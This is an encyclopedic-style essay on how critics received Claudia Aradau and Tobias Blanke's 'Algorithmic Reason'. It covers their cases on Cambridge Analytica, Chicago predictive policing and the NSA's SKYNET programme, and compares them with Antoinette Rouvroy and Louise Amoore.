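# Reception and criticism of Claudia Aradau's account of algorithmic governance

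## What Aradau and Blanke argue

Police departments use algorithms to decide where to send patrols, intelligence agencies to pick suspects out of telephone records, charities to forecast how long people will stay displaced, and political campaigns to choose which voters see which advertisement. "Algorithmic governance" usually refers both to this use of algorithms to order social life and to research on whether such use is legitimate, efficient and fair. Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke argue that one way of reasoning connects all these cases. They call it algorithmic reason and present the full theory in *Algorithmic Reason* (2022).

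Aradau is Professor of International Politics at King's College London and works on security, surveillance and borders. According to her university profile, *Professor Claudia Aradau*, the book won a 2023 prize from the International Studies Association's science, technology and arts section. Blanke is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Humanities at the University of Amsterdam, with a background in computer science and political philosophy. Their collaboration matters because few political theorists could have rebuilt a predictive policing model to see how it works.

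Aradau and Blanke were publishing together by 2015, when *The (Big) Data-security assemblage* appeared, but the book's main ideas go back to two later articles. In *Politics of prediction* (2017), they argued that when security professionals predict with big data, the prediction works in the intervals between data points, which they called "between-ness", whereas older techniques of government worked on the individual or the population. In *Governing others* (online 2017, print 2018), they argued that intelligence agencies searching a mass of data for a dangerous person now look for an anomaly rather than an enemy or a deviant. The book treats both ideas as workings of a single rationality.

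### Governmentality and algorithmic reason

The term "rationality" draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's theory of governmentality, which treats power less as command and prohibition than as the shaping of people's conduct through knowledge and technique. A health ministry that compiles mortality tables, publishes dietary advice and taxes sugar governs in this sense, though it forbids nothing. So does a person who counts calories, because for Foucault government includes what people do to themselves. Foucault presented his account of security in his 1977–78 lecture course, *Security, Territory, Population*. Bigo (2024) discusses the legacy of these lectures in *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security*. Aradau and Blanke develop their argument by contrast with two older forms of power: discipline, which trains individual bodies in schools, barracks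 and factories, and biopolitics, which manages whole populations through measures such as birth rates and averages.

Their own puzzle is why such different organisations reach for the same tool. Save the Children worked with Boston Consulting Group on a prototype to predict the scale and duration of a displacement, so that aid workers could choose between trucking in water and building a pipeline. Meanwhile the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was urging security agencies to learn from online advertising. Aradau and Blanke define algorithmic reason as the rationality that makes algorithms look like the common answer to problems so far apart. It appeals through a promise of more precise knowledge and more efficient decisions. (The legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy had used the phrase earlier, in a narrower sense.)

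Algorithmic reason in this sense is a pattern that recurs in what people do with data, not a property of computer code or a doctrine that anyone professes. To establish that the pattern exists, Aradau and Blanke look for the same operations in unrelated places, and they organize the book accordingly. The first part, on rationalities, describes how algorithms produce knowledge and decisions. The second, on materializations, traces those operations in the making of dangerous "others", the power of digital platforms and the production of economic value. Its cases include apps that humanitarian agencies built for refugees and patents held by the music service Spotify. The last part, on interventions, covers attempts to govern the algorithms themselves through ethics, accountability and national regulation.

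### Decomposition and recomposition

Cambridge Analytica was a British firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Some of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz by the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan. About 270,000 people downloaded the quiz app, which also collected data from their friends' profiles. Facebook estimated that Kogan obtained data on 87 million users as a result. The firm bought far more data on the open market. The UK Information Commissioner cited one estimate of over 130 billion data points, mainly about American voters.

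Some observers of the scandal thought the firm knew individual voters intimately enough to steer them, while others thought it had sold its clients a myth. Aradau and Blanke take neither side. They are interested in an old difficulty in governing that both camps took for granted. A state can use statistics to learn about its population, but only by averaging individuals away, while a case file on one person reveals little about the population. Foucault treated the government of "all and each" as a standing tension.

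Big data promises to dissolve the divide between populations and individuals in two steps. Decomposition breaks people and populations into fragments, such as a magazine subscription, a car model or a "like". Recomposition then assembles the fragments into groups that appear in no census, and also into profiles of single people. Because groups and profiles are made of the same fragments, an analyst can move from the electorate to one voter and back without changing method. In the book's simplest example, a computer can cut the word "data" into the three-letter pieces "dat" and "ata", do the same to every word in a library, and rebuild from the pieces whatever larger unit the analyst wants.

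The same chapter extends the argument to truth. Data scientists such as Alex "Sandy" Pentland and Seth Stephens-Davidowitz trust what people do, such as where they go and what they type into Google, over what they say about themselves. Foucault studied confession, in which people become governable by telling the truth about themselves. Aradau and Blanke call the newer arrangement "truth-doing". In it, small and often unconscious acts replace confession, provided a device can record them as structured data.

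Much of the evidence for what Cambridge Analytica knew comes from its chief executive, Alexander Nix, who had good reason to exaggerate. The Information Commissioner's investigation found widely used algorithms and standard software libraries. This supports Aradau and Blanke's argument, since they want to describe an ordinary way of working, not a secret weapon. But with this evidence, the chapter establishes only what practitioners promise and attempt, not whether recomposed voters behave as the profile predicts. This matters to the theory only if someone wants to infer that the governing succeeds.

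### Partitioning Chicago

Drawing a line between people is a different operation from knowing them. To examine it, Aradau and Blanke turn to predictive policing and follow an algorithm through its steps, which is unusual in the literature.

CivicScape, a company founded by former Chicago police commander Brett Goldstein, published its code on GitHub at a time when critics were attacking predictive software as secret and discriminatory. It did not publish its data, so Aradau and Blanke built a partial reconstruction from the Chicago police's open records of reported crime from 2001 onwards. Each incident in the records has twenty-two features, including the type of offence, city block, police beat, ward, latitude and longitude.

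A machine-learning program treats each feature as one axis of an abstract space, the feature space, and each incident as a point in it. Deciding then means partitioning the space, or cutting it in two. Points on one side count as high crime and points on the other as low, and where the cut falls depends on the distances between points.

Distance in turn depends on how the analyst chooses to record location. In an invented example, police have recorded a burglary at one address. Place P is 150 metres away, across the boundary of a police beat, and place Q is 900 metres away but inside the same beat as the burglary. If the analyst records coordinates and treats places within 500 metres of the burglary as suspicious, P is suspicious and Q is not. If the analyst records only the beat, the result is reversed, because Q shares the burglary's beat and P does not.

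The actual exercise had more steps, and each one changed the result. Aradau and Blanke first grouped the incidents by location and made a heat map of the city, which showed three hotspots. Without the heat map, the same crimes appeared spread across the whole of Chicago. They then trained a decision tree, an algorithm that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and applied it to every possible location in the city, including those where the police had recorded nothing. The tree was less than 80 per cent accurate. It found two of the three hotspots but missed the one in the inner city because the points there were too close together. It also marked potential new hotspots elsewhere, which made places with no recorded crime suspicious.

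Aradau and Blanke produced over a hundred different partitions by trying other algorithms and settings. The best was well over 85 per cent accurate, and latitude and longitude were among the strongest predictors throughout. Because a plot of the real data would have been unreadable, they illustrated the partitions by running two algorithms on 150 simulated points. The decision tree produced disconnected patches, whereas the neural network produced one connected region with a far more intricate edge. CivicScape itself combined a hundred neural networks for violent crime in Chicago and redrew its partitions daily or even hourly.

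This is good evidence that the line is unstable and that no single person draws it. It is weaker evidence about CivicScape, because the company's own data and results were unavailable. Aradau and Blanke also do not count how many streets changed sides from one partition to the next. The model's 85 per cent accuracy is measured against what the police recorded, and the list contained no white-collar offences, so the figure does not mean that the model found 85 per cent of crime.

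In a well-known 2016 test of PredPol, a rival product, the data scientists Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran its algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland and compared the results with public health data on drug use. They found that the algorithm reinforced the bias in the arrest records, which supports the usual criticism that the fault comes from the data. Aradau and Blanke accept this but add that partitioning also creates differences, as it did in their exercise when the decision tree marked places without any record.

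Aradau and Blanke borrow their account of responsibility from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who corresponded with Claude Eatherly, one of the pilots in the Hiroshima mission. Anders thought that modern work splits an act into gestures so small that nobody can imagine their combined effect. Choosing a column in a spreadsheet is such a gesture. The comparison is a strong one for a burglary forecast, and Aradau and Blanke acknowledge that algorithms have destroyed nothing on a nuclear scale. But it explains why they distrust describing algorithms as sovereigns that issue verdicts. The Chicago exercise consisted of a series of adjustments, some of them their own, with no identifiable moment of decision.

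### Anomaly detection

The third chapter moves from suspicious places to suspicious people. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that analysed metadata from mobile phone networks in Pakistan, including records of calls, travel and changes of handset or SIM card. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden show that it singled out Ahmad Zaidan. They list him as a member of Al Qaeda, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. Only his job at Al Jazeera, where he was Islamabad bureau chief, was public knowledge.

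Intelligence analysts had long relied on contact chaining, which starts from a known suspect and traces the people the suspect phones, then the people they phone. Anomaly detection needs no known suspect. A program models the regular pattern of the data, and the analyst flags whatever departs from it, such as a small group of people who phone one another constantly and hardly anyone else. The data are too extensive to analyse by hand. When the US military's research agency DARPA called for such methods after the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood base, it calculated that one year of data on 65,000 personnel would produce a network of about 15 million nodes and 4.7 billion links.

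Aradau and Blanke argue that the anomaly is a new figure in the history of suspicion. They draw on Georges Canguilhem, a historian of medicine, who noted that "anomaly" comes from a Greek word for uneven ground and has nothing to do with norms. An anomaly need only differ slightly from its surroundings, whereas an enemy belongs to a side and an abnormal person violates a standard. The slides could therefore describe Zaidan as both a journalist and a militant without anyone having to resolve the conflict. He also has little to rebut, because no accusation accompanies the label.

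Aradau and Blanke also make a claim about race, using the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "nanoracism" for racism that focuses on small everyday details. The program doesn't need a racial category, but it operates within a war that already exposes people in some countries, but not others, to drone strikes. In the exposed countries, a trivial irregularity in someone's phone use can put their life in danger.

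SKYNET fits the concept less neatly than Aradau and Blanke suggest. The slides describe a search for people who use their phones "in similar ways", and the programme drew on the behaviour of earlier targets. Zaidan may therefore have attracted attention as much because he resembled a courier, as a reporter who meets militants would, as because he stood out. It is also unproven that being flagged led to being targeted for killing. In March 2017 Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the Trump administration, alleging that it had put them on a "Kill List" for drone strikes. Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not adequately alleged a link between SKYNET and that list. The claim by Kareem, an American citizen who reported five near misses in Syria, proceeded until the government invoked state secrecy, and an appeals court later held that even his inference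 that the United States had targeted him was implausible. Aradau and Blanke write that both men have "most likely been targeted". The leaked slides show that the NSA singled Zaidan out, but the court record does not establish that either man was targeted. Aradau and Blanke see the state's refusal to confirm or deny the consequences of a designation as part of the problem, because it prevents people from contesting the designation.

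### Scenes, and the quarrel with "governance"

Aradau and Blanke deliberately study public controversies, such as Cambridge Analytica, predictive policing and SKYNET. They take from the philosopher Jacques Rancière the method of the scene, in which the unit of study is a dispute. The researcher watches who enters the dispute and what becomes visible as it unfolds, rather than deciding beforehand which actors or devices are important. The disputes that matter involve dissensus, which is open conflict over what the problem is and who may speak about it. Aradau and Blanke used an eclectic mix of methods, reading patents and court filings, walking round trade exhibitions, and taking apart humanitarian apps.

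Aradau and Blanke also use scenes to address a dispute over how new algorithmic governance is. Some writers see a rupture. The philosopher John Danaher warns of "algocracy", rule by algorithm, and Rouvroy and Thomas Berns describe a form of power that bypasses reflective human subjects. Others stress continuity, as the sociologist Ruha Benjamin does when she shows algorithms reproducing old racial hierarchies under a neutral appearance. Aradau and Blanke take a position between the two, claiming a distinctive change but not a radical break. Chicago police focused on particular neighbourhoods long before they used feature spaces but, unlike a pin map, the partition of a feature space can be redrawn every hour and extended to places without any record.

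This position is sensible but safe, since almost any finding can be described as partly new and partly old. It is most informative where they name the exact operation that differs, as they do in the Chicago case, and least informative where they write of "entanglements" of old and new. Their choice of scenes also weakens their conclusion that algorithmic power meets friction and resistance and does not simply abolish politics. They selected their cases for being contested, which excluded any credit score or welfare check that nobody disputes.

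Their emphasis on conflict also separates them from research on algorithmic governance. In their introduction, they object that researchers in this field tend to treat algorithms as stable tools, assume that these tools have the power to steer society, and then ask how better rules could make them legitimate. They also cite the political theorist William Walters's complaint that scholars of governance imagine a peaceful world in which stakeholders can solve nearly every major problem by cooperating. Aradau and Blanke start from unequal relations between those who govern and those who are governed, and expect the struggle to continue after the rules are in place. Reviewers have nonetheless classified their work as "algorithmic governance". The label is harmless as the name of a field, but it can lead readers to expect a proposal for governing algorithms well, which Aradau and Blanke did not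 set out to write.

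## What reviewers said about the book and its use of Foucault

Little has been written in response to *Algorithmic Reason*, and much of it comes from scholars in the same critical tradition. Jennifer Forestal (2023), of Loyola University Chicago, reviewed it for political theorists in *Perspectives on Politics*. Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi, of Sciences Po Law School, read it as an international lawyer in "Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies" (2024), a thirteen-page essay in the *European Journal of International Law*.

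The journal *Political Geography* published a forum on the book, *Reading Algorithmic reason* (2024), with contributions from Rocco Bellanova, Ryan Burns, Mignot-Mahdavi, and Jean-Christophe Plantin of the media and communications department at the London School of Economics. Aradau and Blanke also contributed, so the forum is a good place to look for their answers to critics. Bellanova studies how digital data enter the work of government. A University of Amsterdam lecture notice, *Synthetic Vision/Algorithmic Violence* (2025), places this work between politics, law, and science and technology studies.

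Researchers in science and technology studies also discussed the book in person. The STS-MigTec network held a session on it in *Talking Books*, an event series for scholars of migration, borders and technology. The network then held a "Readers meet Authors" event with Aradau, Blanke and Huub Dijstelbloem, a philosopher who writes about border technology.

Several of these reviewers work on ideas close to the book's. Aradau and Blanke cite Bellanova's work in it, and Mignot-Mahdavi's own book on drones treats law and technology as parts of the same machinery. Their objections on matters of theory carry weight because they do not come from hostility to the project. A police analyst or a computer scientist would probably have raised other points, such as whether the Chicago reconstruction is a good model.

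### A crowded shelf

Jan Teurlings (2024), who teaches at the University of Amsterdam, as Blanke does, gives the clearest account of where the book belongs among others on algorithms, at the start of a review of Nancy Ettlinger's *Algorithms and the Assault on Critical Thought*. Teurlings begins with Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), on the opacity of algorithmic decisions, and Taina Bucher's *If... Then* (2018), on algorithms as ways of ordering the world. Teurlings then lists Safiya Noble's and Ruha Benjamin's studies of how software reproduces racial and gender bias while appearing to remove it. Virginia Eubanks did similar work on economic inequality. Aradau and Blanke come last, for tracing a new political rationality across many unrelated fields.

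Teurlings groups Aradau and Blanke with Pasquale, Bucher and Eubanks, who ask how algorithms help to govern particular populations. He lists Noble, Benjamin and Eubanks as the writers most concerned with oppression, but not Aradau and Blanke. The omission is a little unfair to their chapter on SKYNET, which makes an argument about race, but it reflects the balance of the book. He also remarks that it is hard to bring anything entirely new to such a crowded field, and he describes Aradau and Blanke's contribution as the claim that one rationality runs through all the cases.

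Forestal presents the book similarly. She contrasts it with the public debate about how large a role algorithms should have in decisions, and she treats algorithmic reason as a way of knowing comparable to neoliberalism or statistical reasoning. In her summary, algorithmic reason is new because it blurs the distinction between large and small. She follows the consequences through the later chapters, where enemies become anomalies, infrastructure becomes platforms, and companies create value by recombining old content.

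Mignot-Mahdavi calls the book an "indispensable companion" for international lawyers who read beyond their own discipline. She mainly praises its cases. One is that of the Facebook content moderators, who brought their class action in one place although the company they work for operates everywhere. Another is that of refugees who cannot use digital payments, either because their host country is under international sanctions or because they lack identity documents. These cases interest her because they do not fit the divisions between national and international, or public and private, on which her field relies. In her view, Aradau and Blanke show how dispersed these systems are while still attending to their effects on people's lives.

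Her essay also develops an argument about law and ethics from the book. Her two main doubts about the book's theory are about how Aradau and Blanke use Foucault and whether they need a master concept.

### The individual and the population

Aradau and Blanke conclude that algorithmic reason transcends the binary of individual and population because it works by decomposition and recomposition. Mignot-Mahdavi disagrees in a footnote, arguing that an attempt to monitor the whole population person by person strengthens the binary because it reflects an obsession with it. She also does not think the ambition is new, and refers the reader to *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault's 1975 history of the prison.

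The pages she cites describe eighteenth-century schools, barracks, hospitals and workshops, whose managers gave every person a fixed place in an ordered space. One of Foucault's examples is a factory for printed cotton at Jouy, near Versailles. The printing tables stood in rows, and a supervisor walking down the central aisle could watch the entire workforce and compare each worker with the others.

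The Jouy example supports Mignot-Mahdavi's point that the ambition to govern "all and each" is old, but it is less useful against the book's account of what has changed. The supervisor at Jouy knew the whole by looking at its members, who were all in one building. A population, in the sense Foucault gave the word a few years later, has birth and death rates that nobody can observe by walking past people, so governments needed statistics to know it. Aradau and Blanke take their problem from this later work. They agree that the ambition is old and claim only that the means of achieving it are new.

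The strength of Aradau and Blanke's claim is harder to establish, because their wording shifts in chapter 1. They first write that algorithmic reason "promises to transcend" the distinctions between small and large, part and whole. A page later they drop "promises" and write that it "transcends the binaries", including that of individual and collective. They make the same unqualified statement when they explain why it is politically attractive. Towards the end of the discussion of Cambridge Analytica, they write that it "transcends limitations" of knowledge and government, then refer in the next sentence to its "distinctive promise". In a passage from the book's conclusion that Mignot-Mahdavi cites, they describe rationalities that "promise to revitalize governing practices by transcending binaries".

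Mignot-Mahdavi is right to resist if Aradau and Blanke mean that algorithmic systems actually govern both individuals and the whole. She has less to dispute if they are only describing a promise, since she also writes of systems that "build on the promise" of governing both. Aradau and Blanke state the stronger claim outright often enough in chapter 1 that she has not misread it, but the evidence from Cambridge Analytica supports only the weaker claim because it concerns what practitioners promised and attempted.

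Forestal also took the strong version from the book. She writes that algorithmic reason "dismantles the very distinction" between the large scale and the small. But in the previous sentence she describes algorithms as moving continuously between the two scales, which requires that there still be two. Aradau and Blanke have the same difficulty near the end of chapter 1, where they call the individual and the population "inextricably entwined and infinitely extricable", because two things can be extricated from each other only if they remain different.

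Part of the disagreement comes from the word "binary", which can mean a barrier between two methods or a pair of targets. Suppose an employment office keeps a table of unemployment by district and a paper file on each claimant. Staff have to start again to get from the table to the files. The office then puts everything into one database, where a clerk can open a district's rate, see the claimants behind it and rank them by how far they depart from the local pattern. The barrier between table and file has gone, as Aradau and Blanke would expect. But the clerk now constantly compares each claimant with the population, so the individual and the population both matter more as targets, which is Mignot-Mahdavi's point. The two positions are compatible, and "bridges" would have been a safer verb than "transcends".

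Even the link between individuals and populations is older than chapter 1 suggests. The historian of statistics Alain Desrosières argued that statistics had long mediated between institutions that deal with individuals, such as courts, and activities that deal with whole populations, such as insurance. Aradau and Blanke report this argument but reply in a footnote that the movement seems to go only one way. Yet they themselves describe it as running both from single cases to aggregates and from aggregates to decisions about single cases. A car insurer does both when it turns past claims into a table of rates and then uses the table to price one driver's policy. Algorithms do work faster and sort people more finely, since an insurer with a printed table could not regroup drivers every time new data arrived, or define a group by a magazine subscription and a mortgage.

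Aradau and Blanke make a better argument elsewhere in the chapter, which Mignot-Mahdavi does not discuss. They write that a "big data composite" has replaced the singular individual. A case file describes someone with a history, whereas a voter's profile combines fragments whose meaning depends on everyone else's data, so the profile can change even when the voter does nothing. On this view, the old binary has lost one of its terms, and the individual campaigners target is no longer the one a doctor or judge examined. But the argument is limited because the composite still leads back to a person. An advertisement reaches one voter, and the SKYNET slides named one journalist.

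### Whether the book needs a single concept

At the end of her essay, Mignot-Mahdavi asks whether Aradau and Blanke "really need the concept" of algorithmic reason to do what they do so well. She suspects they want one term to capture everything algorithmic government produces. She thinks this wish is part of the modern ambition to make the study of society a science, an ambition they otherwise criticise. International lawyers have struggled to free themselves from the same habit, and she sees it in the book on "rare but noticeable occasions".

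Some of her evidence is weak. She lists unblocking "the impasses of knowledge" among Aradau and Blanke's own aspirations. In the introduction, however, they use these words to describe how algorithmic reason gives the people who govern a way past the old choice between studying individuals and studying populations. They are describing someone else's confidence in knowledge. Her quotation of their refusal to grant algorithms too much "messiness" is better evidence, because there they state their own view.

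The refusal is part of Aradau and Blanke's defence of the concept in the introduction, written before any reviewer had attacked it. Like anthropologists and media scholars, they hold that an algorithm in use is rarely one thing. Programmers assemble it from reusable pieces of code shared across the internet, and the same pieces appear in thousands of systems. For this reason, the anthropologist Nick Seaver warned against treating algorithms as more coherent than they are in practice. Aradau and Blanke accept the warning but think it can be taken too far. If every installation is a special case, nobody can diagnose how the same techniques come to circulate among armies, police forces and advertisers.

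Aradau and Blanke compare the problem to an older debate over capitalism. The political theorist Wendy Brown describes neoliberalism as a drive to give every part of life an economic form, while other scholars study "actually existing neoliberalism", which differs from place to place. Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson showed that the two approaches can be combined, since capital follows a systemic logic but also exploits existing differences and creates new ones. Aradau and Blanke want the concept of algorithmic reason to work in the same way. In the conclusion they add that by "reason" they make no "claim to totality", and that algorithmic reason exists alongside neoliberal and statistical reason without replacing either.

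This answers the charge of scientism well, because a doctor who gives one name to varied symptoms has not claimed to explain all illness. It is less convincing on whether a general term is needed, since such a term is useful only if the cases it covers have something definite in common.

The strongest candidate is decomposition, which Aradau and Blanke find in the profiling of voters, in digital platforms and in the making of economic value. Spotify fits well, since they argue that the company gets more value from a limited stock of music by adding data about ever smaller details of lived experience, the same kind of material that a voter's profile contains. Platforms fit less well, because their engineers break up software so that developers elsewhere can build the pieces into their own products and come to depend on the platform. This gives the platform power, but not knowledge about anyone.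 The resemblance to profiling is suggestive, but a reader could consistently accept the account of platforms and reject the account of voters.

The single concept is more useful for explaining a puzzle that Aradau and Blanke raise in the introduction. Reports on the Chicago police's own predictive software concluded that it "didn't work", and evaluators reached similar verdicts on several other programmes, yet companies kept producing and selling such software. A study of one vendor or one police department could hardly explain this, because the buying continued in so many places. A shared belief that data will bring precision and efficiency could explain it, but so could skilled salesmanship or police chiefs copying one another. Choosing between these explanations would require studying how departments decided to buy the software.

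Other scholars besides Aradau and Blanke want a general term. In *Algorithmic Regimes*, Jarke, Prietl and colleagues (2024) propose the concept in their title for the way algorithms are changing what counts as valid knowledge across society. They too start from Foucault, using his idea of a "regime of truth", the procedures by which a society accepts some statements as true. The volume includes a chapter on governmentality and prediction by one of its editors, Simon Egbert. Blanke co-edits the series in which the volume appeared, so its similarity to his own book is not independent support for that book. The plural "regimes" does avoid part of Mignot-Mahdavi's complaint, because it allows that a police force and a music service settle what is true in different ways, whereas Aradau and Blanke have to show that one rationality is at work in both.

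## Comparisons with Antoinette Rouvroy and Louise Amoore

Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, wrote about "algorithmic reason" nine years before Aradau and Blanke used the phrase in the title of their book. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, published *Cloud Ethics* in 2020, two years before their book. All four draw on Foucault, and none hopes to return control of algorithms to a rational, self-governing individual. They disagree about how much politics remains possible once algorithms are in use, and about where resistance can start.

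Aradau and Blanke argue openly with Rouvroy. Their index of names lists Amoore on only three pages, where they cite her in support but do not compare her theory with their own. A comparison with Amoore therefore has to start from their book and hers.

### Data behaviourism

Rouvroy (2013) begins *The end(s) of critique* with a change in how organisations know people, which she calls data behaviourism. They predict what people will want or do from data alone, without considering people's motives or what they say about themselves. One of her examples is Farecast, a service within Microsoft's Bing search engine that examined 225 billion flight and price records to advise travellers when to buy a plane ticket. Its advice could be useful even if nobody knew why fares rose.

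In older statistics, an epidemiologist who suspected that a well was spreading cholera could count the cases and find that the suspicion was wrong. Data mining starts without a suspicion, and whatever happens next becomes new data that refines the model, whether or not it fits the old pattern. Engineers still check that the system does its job, but Rouvroy thinks that nothing outside the system ever tests its patterns. Official statistics also required people to agree on what to count. When a ministry ranks hospitals by waiting time, doctors can object that waiting time is the wrong measure, but a profile assembled from thousands of correlations contains no such convention to dispute.

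This matters to her because she follows the sociologist Luc Boltanski in distinguishing "reality", the orderly picture of things that institutions build, from "the world", which is whatever actually happens. Critics draw on mismatches between the two, as when a claimant recorded as fit for work arrives at the office unable to stand. If officials treat the database as the world itself, they stop looking for these mismatches.

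Rouvroy developed the term "algorithmic governmentality" with the philosopher Thomas Berns to describe government based on this knowledge. She contrasts it with law. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, wrote that a law gives a direction and adds an inducement, such as a punishment. People can still disobey and then explain themselves to a judge. Algorithmic government instead rearranges people's surroundings so that some acts become impossible or never come to mind, or it sends an alert that triggers a reflex. For example, a driver can break a speed limit and argue about it in court, but a car that cannot exceed the limit removes both options.

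This kind of government therefore works on what people could do. In a later interview, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) gives the example of premature death. An insurer's system may treat a person's friends, diet and late nights watching Netflix as signals, with no theory of how any of them causes death. If the signals suggest a high risk, the insurer may treat the person as already carrying it and cancel the policy.

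### What happens to the subject

Rouvroy describes this as government "without subject". It uses fragments of data about a person and patterns across many people, without asking the person for an explanation. She disagrees with the surveillance scholars who expect people to behave cautiously because someone may be watching. She argues that people cannot adjust to a statistical pattern nobody has shown them, as they can to a norm they can see.

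Much of this reappears in Aradau and Blanke's work. Their "decomposition" also breaks people into fragments, and their "truth-doing" is close to data behaviourism, since both describe recorded acts replacing testimony. Neither their argument nor Rouvroy's depends on whether the predictions are accurate. For Rouvroy, "algorithmic reason" is the logic of data mining and profiling, which succeeds to the extent that it helps public and private bureaucracies anticipate what people might do. Aradau and Blanke credit her with the first use of the phrase.

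Rouvroy says that algorithmic governance produces no kind of subject, whereas Aradau and Blanke conclude that it produces "multiplicities of subjects", including the dangerous anomaly and the refugee whom agencies promise to process more efficiently. The case of Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom the SKYNET programme singled out, shows that they are partly using "subject" in two different senses. SKYNET produced no subject in the sense of someone who answers for himself, because nobody asked Zaidan anything, but it certainly produced one in the sense of a position in which other people place someone.

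Rouvroy differs more substantially from Aradau and Blanke over what algorithms govern. She thinks they govern uncertainty about human action, which affects everyone in much the same way. Aradau and Blanke think they govern the line between self and other, so they have to ask who is treated as other. Race is central to their account of SKYNET but hardly figures in Rouvroy's chapter. Rouvroy's theory explains why a person flagged by a program has no one to reply to, but it is much less helpful in explaining why the same flag means a refused insurance policy in one country and possible exposure to a drone strike in another.

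### Whether politics survives

Aradau and Blanke group Rouvroy and Berns with writers who treat algorithmic power mainly as domination. They report that Rouvroy and Berns see algorithmic governmentality as "highly depoliticizing". Aradau and Blanke say they want to avoid such "narratives of loss", and they end by claiming to have shown that algorithmic reason "does not undo democracy, reflexivity, or political action".

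Rouvroy gave them grounds for this reading. In the interview, she says that people still imagine other futures but that their imagination "is no longer taken into account". She calls this the death of politics because, in her view, politics tries to go beyond the present state of affairs, while optimisation keeps that state as favourable as possible to certain interests. In the earlier chapter, she writes that algorithmic government "eradicates the conditions of critique".

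But in the same chapter Rouvroy makes a milder claim, that the turn to data leaves human agency and reflection "untouched" and draws attention away from them. Her other work also suggests that she still expected institutions to act. She wrote *Of Data and Men* (2016), a report on fundamental rights and big data, for a data protection committee of the Council of Europe. A talk she gave in 2014, published as Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*, has a subtitle that refers to a move from algorithmic governmentality "to a New Rule of Law".

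Aradau and Blanke's best-known counterexample is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it. Over 1,000 researchers supported them in a separate letter, which also raised the question of whether American targeted killings were legal. Google withdrew from the project. Aradau and Blanke also discuss people who refused facial recognition and content moderators who sued Facebook.

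These cases refute the claim that politics is dead, if it is taken literally. They are much weaker evidence against Rouvroy's main argument, which concerns the people a system profiles. The Google employees were building the system, and the moderators were suing over their working conditions. Neither group was responding to a profile of itself. A counterexample to Rouvroy's argument would be someone who learned of a profile, disputed it, and made the people using it reply.

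Zaidan came close to doing this. He reached a court, the kind of place Rouvroy wants to defend, but the judge dismissed his claim. Aradau and Blanke write that anomalies "cannot enter channels of causality and accountability" for early deaths, and that collective subjectivity is becoming "increasingly difficult to imagine and construct". Their view of the situation of the person under suspicion is closer to Rouvroy's than their criticism of her suggests.

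Aradau and Blanke disagree with Rouvroy about where resistance begins. Rouvroy argues that tools for privacy and transparency achieve little because they operate within algorithmic government, and that "recalcitrance must come from outside" it. Aradau and Blanke follow Foucault in holding that resistance arises within relations of power. The Google letter supports their view, because its signatories worked inside the company and the company needed their labour.

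Rouvroy, like Aradau and Blanke, places her hopes in "scenes", but they mean different things by the word. For Rouvroy a scene is a setting such as a court, a legislature, a theatre or a laboratory, where people must appear and speak, and where the procedure takes time. She regards the slowness of law as one of its merits. Van Den Meerssche and Gordon (2021), in a draft paper, accordingly list her among scholars who found values such as delay and contestation hidden in court-centred ways of judging. For Aradau and Blanke a scene is a dispute and "not an institution", so it can break out in an office. Someone who has lost an insurance policy because of a profile needs a scene in Rouvroy's sense, since a lone policyholder can hardly start a public controversy. The Google employees had no right to a hearing on Project Maven, so they had to create a dispute themselves.

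Neither account shows how often people manage to contest an algorithm, because Rouvroy's chapter contains no case study and Aradau and Blanke studied only contested cases.

### Amoore and partial accounts

Most proposals for ethical algorithms would have engineers open the black box, remove the bias and keep a human in control. Amoore thinks these proposals all mistakenly assume that somebody could in principle give a complete account of a decision. She follows the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that people cannot give a complete account even of themselves and their reasons, because too many relationships formed them, some before they could speak.

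Amoore extends the point to machines. An algorithm's output depends on data from countless people and on the weights and thresholds it learned in training, and no engineer can recount all of this. She says that algorithms also give accounts of themselves, in that their outputs and errors reveal something of how they tell one thing from another. If opacity is common to people and machines, it is neither a defect that transparency will cure nor an excuse for avoiding responsibility. Ethics therefore has to begin from the partial accounts that exist.

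This gives Amoore a different use for bias. Dwyer and O'Grady introduce five commentaries on her book *Cloud Ethics* in a review forum of the same title. One contributor, Pip Thornton of the University of Edinburgh, highlights Amoore's view that biases, assumptions and weights are "routes into opening up their politics". For example, a setting that makes a system more likely to flag one neighbourhood than another is a choice people can argue over, and a promise to remove all bias would conceal that choice.

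Rouvroy and Amoore both cite Butler. Rouvroy takes from Butler the idea that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, whether or not it is true, so a government that never asks for such an account harms them. Amoore stresses that every such account must be incomplete. Court hearings therefore matter more to Rouvroy than to Amoore. Rouvroy says of the autonomous liberal subject that there has "never been anything to be nostalgic about", but she thinks the law must continue to presuppose it.

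Where Aradau and Blanke cite Amoore, they agree with her. Early in the book they borrow the phrase "little analytics" from an article she wrote with Volha Piotukh to describe techniques that turn big data into chains of small associations. In their chapter on ethics they quote her remark that ethical algorithms promise to make every political difficulty "tractable and resolvable". On the next page they draw on an article in which Amoore and Rita Raley complain that most ethical responses to digital technology try to restore the human as sovereign.

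The clearest difference is that Amoore offers an ethics, while Aradau and Blanke say that they "do not propose an alternative type of ethics". They study ethics as a technique of government and ask whom it leaves out. They write that drawing attention to uncertainty, ambiguity and "even the opacity of decision-making" is "not sufficient", because those who live with the consequences remain invisible. A reader could take this as a criticism of Amoore, but they name nobody there, and the passage follows a discussion of Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international relations who writes about the ethics of war.

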